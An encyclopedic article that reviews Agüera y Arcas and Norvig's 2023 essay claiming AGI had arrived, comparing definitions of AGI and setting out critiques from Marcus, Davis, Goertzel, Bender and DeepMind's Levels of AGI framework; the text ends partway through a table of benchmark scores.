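# "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here": the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and the dispute it began

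## The essay, its authors and the earlier definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* is an essay by the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, published in October 2023 in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than task-specific ability, but people dispute how well a system must perform to qualify. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading chatbots of the day (ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude) had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They granted that these systems made up citations, repeated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Even so, they expected that people would decades later regard them as the first true AGIs, much as people now regard ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

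The title claims more than the text, which says that "the most important parts" of AGI have been achieved. The only property that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described as achieved without qualification is generality, the breadth of tasks a system can take on, including tasks its designers did not foresee.

When the essay appeared, Agüera y Arcas was a vice president and fellow at Google Research, where he led work on basic AI research, products and infrastructure. Bard was a Google product, so his employer had a stake in the essay's conclusion. Norvig, once Google's director of research, was by then an education fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He had also written the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Stuart Russell. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*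 (2023).

### Language models and narrow AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. Engineers train the model by adjusting its numbers to improve its predictions across an enormous body of writing. Companies then turn it into a chatbot by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

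Some of these predictions are trivial, such as the word after "Humpty", but others are harder. In the introduction to his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas gives the example of a sentence that breaks off before stating the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies. To complete it correctly, a system needs to know the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, and divide one by the other. Almost any written exam question can be posed as an unfinished sentence, so training a system on one task that looks narrow can enable it to attempt thousands.

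A narrow AI system, by contrast, performs one task or a fixed set of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's examples include MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment; IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess; and AlphaGo, a neural network system that played the board game Go. AlphaGo learned its game, while MYCIN followed rules written by people, but neither could do anything outside its own domain. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also consider a model trained on twenty tasks narrow if it can do only those twenty.

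Much of the labour in narrow AI went into labelling examples for each task, whereas language models learn first from unlabelled text. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a Google chatbot, says this method combines so well with larger models and datasets because the text needs no labels. Breadth is separate from skill at a particular task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a 2023 chatbot could lose track of the pieces, but the chatbot could handle a far wider range of tasks.

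### Six definitions before October 2023

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud was worried about factories and armies that could run without people. He defined AGI as AI that at least matches the brain in speed and complexity, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could replace a human mind in nearly any part of industry or war. His examples are running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

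Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions of AGI in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They read Gubrud's as partly a requirement about how a system works internally, because it makes a comparison with the brain. That seems a little unfair, since Gubrud went straight on to write that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in the work. This is still a hard test to pass, because it includes work such as running a mine, which no chatbot of 2023 could have done.

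The AI researchers who popularized the term came up with it independently of Gubrud. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also concedes that "general" is an awkward word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

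Legg and Goertzel used the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which excludes physical work. Morris and colleagues, in a paper co-written with Legg, pointed out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Whether the 2023 chatbots meet it depends on both. The paper rated them, as of September 2023, level with the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding. At most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, it gave them its lowest rating for AI, "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". At those tasks, the chatbots fall short of the definition if they are compared with people who have the relevant skill, but arguably meet it if they are compared with people who have never learned the task. The ratings were approximate and not based on a standard benchmark.

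Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the human out of the picture altogether. They gathered definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, in their framework, is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show, and wins a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The formal measure adds up such performances:

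$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment in the set $E$ of all computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments get more weight than complicated ones.

This measure includes learning, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter said explicitly that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence lies in adapting quickly. The formula gives both a chatbot and a very simple program a score, but it sets no threshold at which intelligence becomes general. The measure is also theoretical and does not apply directly to real systems, a limitation that *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*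 (2011) tried to overcome.

Murray Shanahan's definition in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) also emphasised learning, but returned to humans as the standard for breadth. It describes AGI as artificial intelligence that is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", so a system need not have the skills from the start. Chatbots in 2023 met this definition in part. They could pick up a new task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. But the underlying model did not change during use, so a lesson from one conversation did not by itself carry over to the next, whereas a person who learns a skill such as bookkeeping can still use it months later.

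OpenAI's 2018 charter set the highest bar of the six, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of referring to something measurable. Morris and colleagues objected that some kinds of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that legal or social barriers might keep a capable system from ever doing the paid work. They matched the charter's threshold to performance in the top one per cent of skilled adults, far above the level of the chatbots of 2023.

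Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to judge a machine by what it can get done rather than by what it is. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to turn the money into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought something like this might be as little as two years off, but wrote that "we are not there yet" and named long-range planning and reliable memory as what was missing. He presented the test as a way to identify "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI, rather than as a definition of AGI.

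| Definition | Breadth | Performance | Learning | Autonomy | A 2023 chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs a human mind | Equal to or above the human brain | Acquires general knowledge | Implied, since it replaces people | No |
| Legg and Goertzel, early 2000s | Cognitive tasks people typically do | Roughly human | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on which people |
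| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | All computable environments | A score with no pass mark | Central | The agent chooses its own actions | No threshold to meet |
| Shanahan, 2015 | As broad as a human's | Able to do the tasks | Central | Not stated | In part |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | High | No |
| Suleyman, 2023 | One long commercial project | $1 million from $100,000 | Not stated | High, with human sign-off | No |
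| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Nearly any information task that people can do and put into words | "Competently", with no human benchmark | From the prompt | Not required | Yes, in the authors' judgement |

### What Agüera y Arcas and Norvig kept and dropped

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig kept breadth from the earlier definitions and divided it into topics, tasks, modalities, languages and the ability to take instructions. They also kept the requirement that a system be able to learn, but only in the modest sense of learning from a prompt.

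Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not require AGI to match humans, only to perform "competently". They acknowledged that a model able to pass a law or medical exam was still not fit to be a lawyer or a doctor. In their view, removing every flaw would mean building artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people, which they called "a whole other project". They also dropped Suleyman's criterion of economic output, joking that equating "capable" with "capitalist" seemed dubious, but they did not dispute his facts. They agreed that the models could manage each step of his test in principle, and described systems that could *reliably* carry out the whole operation as "likely imminent", so not yet available. They said the question of whether an LLM has agency needed more thought, and did not make AGI depend on the answer.

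Legg and Hutter's is the closest earlier definition to theirs, and it also sets no human standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig added a threshold to the scale, counting a system as general if it is not confined to the tasks its engineers envisioned. AGI existed in October 2023 by their definition but not by Gubrud's or OpenAI's, so whether it existed depends much more on the choice of definition than on any fact about the chatbots. Others have since returned to measuring AI against humans. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety produced a 2025 framework covering ten cognitive domains, on which that year's GPT-5 scored 57% (Fortune, 2026).

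### Agüera y Arcas's change of mind

Agüera y Arcas once thought otherwise. In 2015 his team at Google began building the next-word predictor for Gboard, the keyboard on Android phones. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he recalled that he "absolutely did not expect" this kind of prediction to produce general intelligence, and knew nobody who did. Like most of his colleagues, he assumed that intelligence would need some special structure, which he called "pixie dust", and that a bigger predictor would only be better at prediction.

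In 2021 Agüera y Arcas spent many late nights talking to LaMDA, a very large next-word predictor. He later described it as "really dumb" next to its successors, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, analyse a short poem, tell a joke and explain why it was funny, and apply a new term once he had defined it. He concluded that the remaining work was a matter of scale and adjustment and required no further fundamental advance. LaMDA did most things poorly, but its breadth and its ability to learn from the prompt impressed him. This probably explains much of the 2023 definition, which keeps those two requirements.

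The story is limited evidence because it is a recollection, five years on, of private conversations, though he tells it in much the same way in the introduction to his book. In the book he also describes asking LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. LaMDA's reply was a denial and a remark that he would have to take its word for it. He concluded that scientists should distrust any claim that something passes every test for a property yet lacks it. This rule is a fair answer to people who call a chatbot's intelligence a mere simulation whatever it does, but it does not address the complaint that the chatbots of 2023 were failing tests. He grants in the same introduction that even later models fell short of the median person on some tests.

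All this is Agüera y Arcas's history, and the essay does not describe how Norvig came to the same view. Agüera y Arcas has stood by that view since, sometimes in softer words. Noema's *The Prospect of ‘More Than Human’ Intelligence* reports that he and James Manyika, also of Google, later wrote that AGI in one sense "may already be here". He was blunter with the Poggio Lab, saying he found it "extremely confusing" that so many researchers still denied general intelligence to these models, though he acknowledged that his was not the majority view.

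## The case that generality is enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Breadth, including tasks that a system's engineers never thought of, is what separates general from narrow intelligence.
2. The way to find out whether a system is intelligent is to test what it can do. How it works inside, and whether it is conscious, are separate questions.
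3. The frontier models of 2023, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of that year, performed competently at nearly any information task that people can do. The task only had to be one that someone could put into words, with a result that someone could measure.
4. The models' remaining faults were faults of performance, and a system can be general without being free of them.
5. Therefore the models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

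The premises about breadth, testing and faults are mostly decisions about what to call AGI. Experiments could refute only the claim that the models performed competently, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig support with examples of what the models could do rather than scores.

### Five kinds of generality

The essay lists five ways in which the models were general. They covered any topic that people had written about online. They could do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, summarising, customer support and using other software to take actions. The most popular ones handled images as well as text, and some systems also worked with audio, video or a robot's sensors and motors. They could converse in dozens of languages and translate even between pairs for which the training data contained no example translations. Lastly, they had "instructability", the ability to take on a new task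 from the prompt.

Most of the argument rests on instructability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard a system as narrow if it can do only what is on a fixed list, however many topics, tasks, media and languages the list covers. In-context learning removes this limit, because a user can simply describe a new task, or show the model a few examples of inputs and outputs and then give it a new input. In one of the essay's examples, the model has to name some "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". Presumably nobody had ever trained a model to find equiantonyms, and people can make up any number of similar tasks. The range of possible tasks therefore grows from whatever was in the training data to whatever someone can describe.

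But a model can accept a description of a task and still get the task wrong, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't report any model's answers. Finding equiantonyms requires counting letters, which language models did badly for years. Robin Sloan's *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's remark that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry".

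### Why others were reluctant

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why most commentators would not call this AGI. They sympathise with the first, which is doubt about the tests. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions too, but developers may have tuned a model to the exact kind of question in the exam. People also tend to mistake fluency for intelligence.

The second reason they give is commitment to rival theories, especially the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by logical rules. They reply that systems built this way were always brittle, because words like "chair" and "red" have only approximate meanings and few inferences hold everywhere (a red chair may also be blue). The third is a wish to keep human beings special. The fourth is worry about AGI's economic effects. They imply that Americans in the 1950s might have welcomed AGI because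 the gains from technology were widely shared, whereas people who expect to lose from it have a motive to deny that it exists.

Explaining why people resist a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. Someone who fears for her job may still be right that a chatbot can't do it. Motives are also easy to find for any position. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab in 2026 that researchers may resist because they are invested in their own exceptional intelligence. Sloan suspects that the AI industry benefits from a goal that keeps moving further away, because it can justify a bit more money and electricity.

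### Construction, tests and consciousness

The essay's better answer to the rival theories is to sort criticisms into two kinds. A prescriptive criticism is that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, whatever tests it passes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. An empirical criticism is that a certain way of building AI won't work, and a system built that way refutes this by passing a well-constructed test.

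This distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer the critics the essay names. Gary Marcus held that a robust system needs machinery for manipulating symbols. His claim is largely empirical. If it is right, systems without such machinery will keep failing, so whether it holds depends on how the models performed on good tests.

The reply to prescriptive criticism faces the standard objection to purely behavioural tests, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A table that listed a good reply to every possible typed input would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't affect his point about what "intelligent" means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that the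 table is narrow because its builders put in every task themselves. But that answer depends on how the table was made, which is the kind of fact they tell their critics to leave out. Their own definition of narrowness is therefore partly about a system's history and not just about what it can do.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate intelligence from consciousness because nobody knows how to measure consciousness. Asking the model doesn't help, since believers will accept a yes, sceptics will call it parroting, and the answer depends on training and prompting. The makers of ChatGPT and Bard had trained both to say no. They add that no account of consciousness would change a system's measured competence at any task. This seems right if AGI means competence. It also means that calling a chatbot AGI implies nothing about its inner life.

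### The ENIAC comparison

Engineers could program ENIAC with sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way that earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer were not. Later computers are faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC already had the essential property, generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models had likewise become general by 2023, even if later models would be better.

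ENIAC is general in a formal sense called universality, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. When the essay appeared, it was still an open question whether language models are universal too. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a deterministic model with a limit on the length of its input can't run every algorithm, but that a Google model could once he connected it to an external memory.

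Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini later showed, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), that the extra memory is unnecessary. They used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, looks up the rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "AB gives C", the string ABBA becomes BBAC. A language model also reads a string and adds to the end of it, so it can act as a Lag system if it follows the rules. Schuurmans and his co-authors built a Lag system of 2,027 rules that can simulate a universal computer, and wrote a single prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

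This doesn't give the ENIAC comparison the formal basis it lacked, because untrained networks have the same property. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) first got Meta's Llama 4 to follow a similar set of 1,857 rules. They then took networks whose internal numbers were still random and trained only a codebook, which translates between the Lag system's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Above a certain size, these networks also followed all 1,857 rules. A random network answers an English question with gibberish, so universality can't be what made the chatbots of 2023 AGI.

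According to Lewandowski and colleagues, training adds programmability, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants. The comparison with ENIAC works better on these terms, because people once needed years of practice to instruct a computer and can now do it in ordinary language. But a correct program on ENIAC gave the right answer unless a part failed, while a chatbot can respond wrongly even to a clear prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute failures to the prompt, since in theory some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a related result, that a single network of fixed size could compute any computable function given the right prompt. Neither result does much to help a user find that prompt.

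The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting at Daily Nous, thinks that much talk of general intelligence wrongly mixes human intelligence with universal computation. He points out that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does, and that speed is plausibly part of intelligence.

### What networks can represent and what they can learn

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also appeal to theory in reply to people who think neural networks can never be intelligent. Given examples of any function that a computer can compute, they write, a network can learn to approximate it to any accuracy. The classic result behind claims like this is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved around 1990. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs $K$, and any margin of error $\varepsilon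 > 0$. Then there is a neural network $g$ with

$$\sup_{x \in K} |f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$$

In words, the network's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the right value for every input in $K$. The theorem holds as long as each artificial neuron applies a continuous, non-polynomial function to its input.

The theorem guarantees that $g$ exists, but not that training will find it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by critics of AGI, makes this objection while accepting that representing functions is not the bottleneck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also treats representing a function and finding the network as separate problems. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) went further, proving that for some standard training problems a good network exists but no algorithm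 can compute it with probability better than one half. Their result concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't rule out learning language.

Encryption is a more familiar example. Any computer can compute a cipher with a fixed secret key, and so can some neural network. But cipher designers rely on nobody being able to learn to do so from examples in any practical amount of time.

The essay's word "learn" is therefore too strong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the theorem against the claim that neural networks can't be intelligent even in principle, and it does weaken that claim. But it doesn't help to show that the models of 2023 had learned what they needed. Agüera y Arcas has more or less accepted this, replying "Exactly" when his interviewer at the Poggio Lab said that universal approximation doesn't establish what is learnable in practice.

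### A continuous scorecard with a break in it

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence is a "multidimensional scorecard" rather than a yes-or-no matter, and that better metrics show it to be continuous. In the same essay they describe "a meaningful discontinuity between narrow and general intelligence", which seems to conflict with the claim that it is continuous.

Agüera y Arcas has since suggested a way to reconcile them. In September 2026 he spoke to Scientific American for Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, which treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. On this view, a system that takes its tasks from a description differs in kind from one whose tasks are fixed when engineers build it, while how well either performs is a matter of degree.

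That explains how the systems receive their tasks better than it explains what they can do. A tiny language model also accepts any task description, but it gets nearly everything wrong. To say that a model *performs* an open-ended range of tasks, we have to decide how often it must succeed. By the essay's own account, success rises gradually as models grow, so where AGI begins is a choice. Agüera y Arcas seems to have moved towards this position himself. In *AI Is Evolving*, he and Manyika wrote that there doesn't appear to be a discrete threshold, "or if there is, we may have already crossed it", and called progress "swift but continuous".

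### Later versions of the argument

By September 2026 Agüera y Arcas was dating AGI to the arrival of language models in general. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The term echoes complexity theory, where a fast method for solving one "complete" problem can be used to solve a whole class of problems quickly. Mastering language would bring broader ability because predicting text well takes knowledge of the world, as the Kilimanjaro example illustrates. In people, by contrast, language is a distinct faculty. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

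This argument explains better than the 2023 essay did why training on one task could produce breadth. But nobody has proved that language is complete in the way complexity theorists prove it of their problems. The argument also depends on what counts as mastery. A perfect predictor would have to get every sum and every fact right wherever the text called for it. The early models were far from perfect, so the argument gives reason to expect general ability to grow as prediction improves, but doesn't show that it had arrived by any particular date.

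In early 2026 the journal Nature published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are AGI. They take AGI to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, with breadth across domains and real skill within them. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability. They think the right comparison is with an individual person. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika had likewise complained that people used to measure AI against any one person and now measure it against everyone.

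Chen and his co-authors arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judge that current models have reached the first two tiers, and argue that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

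Daily Nous and its commenters quote several of their replies to objections:

- **Autonomy.** Models don't form goals of their own, but the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- **Embodiment.** People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio.
- **False statements.** Humans have false memories too, and often assert them with confidence.
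- **Slow learning.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who needed a single year.

The reply about learning is the weakest, because if AGI is defined by the ability to learn, how quickly and efficiently a system learns is part of what is in dispute. The commenter Daniel Story also noticed some tension in treating embodiment as an "anthropocentric bias" after defining AGI by what humans can do, though Chen and his co-authors could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task.

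Other critics attacked the reliance on behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the models' known mechanism explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) objected to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

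The Nature argument is stronger than the 2023 essay's because its standard includes skill as well as breadth. For the same reason, it can't show that the earlier claim was right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes, so those models fell well short of the expert tier.

Sloan, a novelist and programmer, instead dates AGI to 2020, the year OpenAI researchers published a paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. By his account, GPT-3 beat specialised models across a wide range of language tasks, and this open-ended ability surprised even its builders. He argues that "general" is the key word in AGI and that no earlier landmark system was general. He imagines showing the researchers the models of 2026, and is sure they would call those models AGI. That thought experiment supports a date of 2026, but it doesn't show whether the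 researchers would, or should, have called GPT-3 AGI.

Sloan also grants that these models have no access to the physical world and still fail at many symbolic tasks. He writes that they have an "immediate generality", whereas a diligent human has an "eventual generality" and can work out in minutes a new kind of puzzle that a large model struggles with. He doesn't consider this a reason to withhold the name AGI, though it would be one under a definition like Murray Shanahan's, which asks whether a system can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human.

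## The case that the essay lowered the bar, and the evidence since

The essay's first critics thought Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could claim that AGI existed in 2023 only because they had lowered the standard for it. In a reply written with the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

### Marcus and Davis's reply

Whether the charge is fair depends on where the goalposts stood before. In 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as intelligence of any kind that is flexible, general and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI in 2029 would still fail at least three of these five tasks:

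- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

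In 2024 he added that a single system would have to do it, since three separate systems would not be general.

Shane Legg approved of this definition in 2022, and Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, says that Ben Goertzel did too. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg in October 2023 whether he accepted his Google colleagues' argument, he answered diplomatically and, by their account, confirmed that the essay had lowered the bar.

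The essay does set a lower bar than Marcus's definition, because it drops reliability. The charge that it lowered an established bar is weaker, because Marcus's wording was only a year old and Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure had set no human standard. Marcus later accused Legg of lowering the bar as well, complaining in *no virginia agi is not imminent* that Legg's 2023 standard required a machine only to beat ordinary people, whereas two of the five tasks in the bet were beyond most of them.

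Marcus and Davis also disputed the factual claim that the models performed competently at nearly any information task that people can put into words, calling it "obviously not so." The models of 2023 couldn't reliably count, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up, and they were weak at planning. They wrote that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at multiplying five-digit numbers. A child who has learned long multiplication on short numbers can apply it to longer ones, so a model that can't do this has probably not learned the method, even though its training text presumably explained it many times.

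Their next argument was that having many uses doesn't make something intelligent. Engineers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games and later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Scientists built the web to share papers, and shops later moved onto it, but neither GPUs nor the web are AGI. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because a GPU needs a programmer for each new use, while a chatbot can attempt a new task described in plain English. But the argument counts against the essay's analogy with ENIAC, which was general-purpose in much the same way as a GPU and which nobody now calls intelligent.

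Marcus and Davis objected to the phrase "the most important parts" on logical grounds, arguing that nobody can know which parts of AGI matter most "until we get to the finish line". Planning with a detailed and lasting model of the world, for example, might turn out to be central. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that generality is the most important part by definition, but the phrase would then describe only their definition, not how much work remained.

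### Scope, hype and the concept itself

Three weeks before the essay appeared, Goertzel (2023) called language models "closed-scope" systems in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. He argued that they can do only a subset of the tasks people have demonstrated on the internet, but that this range is broader than any one person's and easy to mistake for generality. Human intelligence is more open-ended, he argued, since a century ago nobody had any idea how to do many of the things now described online. He thought language models might form part of a future AGI, but that improving them step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power.

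This directly challenges the essay's claim that in-context learning extends a model's range to anything a user can describe. An invented task such as finding "equiantonyms" only combines opposites and word length, and the training text already contains plenty about both. To refute Goertzel, a model would have to do something that nobody yet knew how to do, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave no example of a model doing so.

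The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called the essay's claim hype in a podcast episode about it, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). Bender said that a language model does the same task, continuing a text, whether it is answering questions, summarising or providing customer support. In her view, people interpret the output as an answer and so supply much of its meaning themselves. She also held that nobody can test an "everything machine", and that the burden of proof lies with those who say they have one, not with critics who reject their tests.

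Bender's point about interpretation applies well to a poem or a chatty summary, where a generous reader can make up for the text's shortcomings, but much less to tasks that software can mark, such as arithmetic. She is right that no finite set of tests can establish competence at everything, though the same is true of people.

Other sceptics doubt that general intelligence exists at all. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

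Psychologists who use the term "general intelligence" usually mean something narrower than AI researchers do, namely that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models' scores on four benchmarks. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. In this sense, the earlier models were more "general" than their far more capable successors. The samples are tiny, but the result illustrates how little this meaning has to do with what Marcus and Norvig were arguing about.

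### The Levels of AGI

A month after the essay, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed rating breadth and skill separately in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They classify a system's generality as narrow or general, and its performance on a scale of six levels. From level 2 upwards, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of people who are fluent in English.

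| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
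| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the essay's definition under "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched many earlier definitions, including Legg's and Shanahan's. They agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial and that what a system can do matters more than how it works. But they objected that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough at those tasks for its breadth to count.

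Morris and colleagues concede something to the essay by labelling ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", which puts it in the same column as a future superintelligence and not in Deep Blue's. Their framework also has gaps. It doesn't list the tasks of which a system must manage "most", and its percentiles measure how good the work is but not how consistent it is. A system could match the median accountant on average and still make occasional mistakes that no accountant would make.

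### What the two sides agreed on

The two sides agreed more about the facts of the 2023 models than their tone suggests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted that the models invented citations, got simple sums wrong and weren't fit to practise law or medicine. Marcus and Davis granted that the models had "remarkable abilities" and could do a variety of language tasks without specific training. Goertzel thought the models' scope was wider than any human's.

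Most of the remaining disagreement was about the word "competently". The models of 2023 were competent at many tasks if the word means making a reasonable attempt that is often right, but not if it means being good enough to rely on. Another question, a factual one, was how much of the models' success came from having seen similar material in training. Marcus and Davis pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on.

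A later test gives a rough measure of how far a 2023 model fell short of an educated person. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and made each ability worth ten points out of a hundred.

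| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
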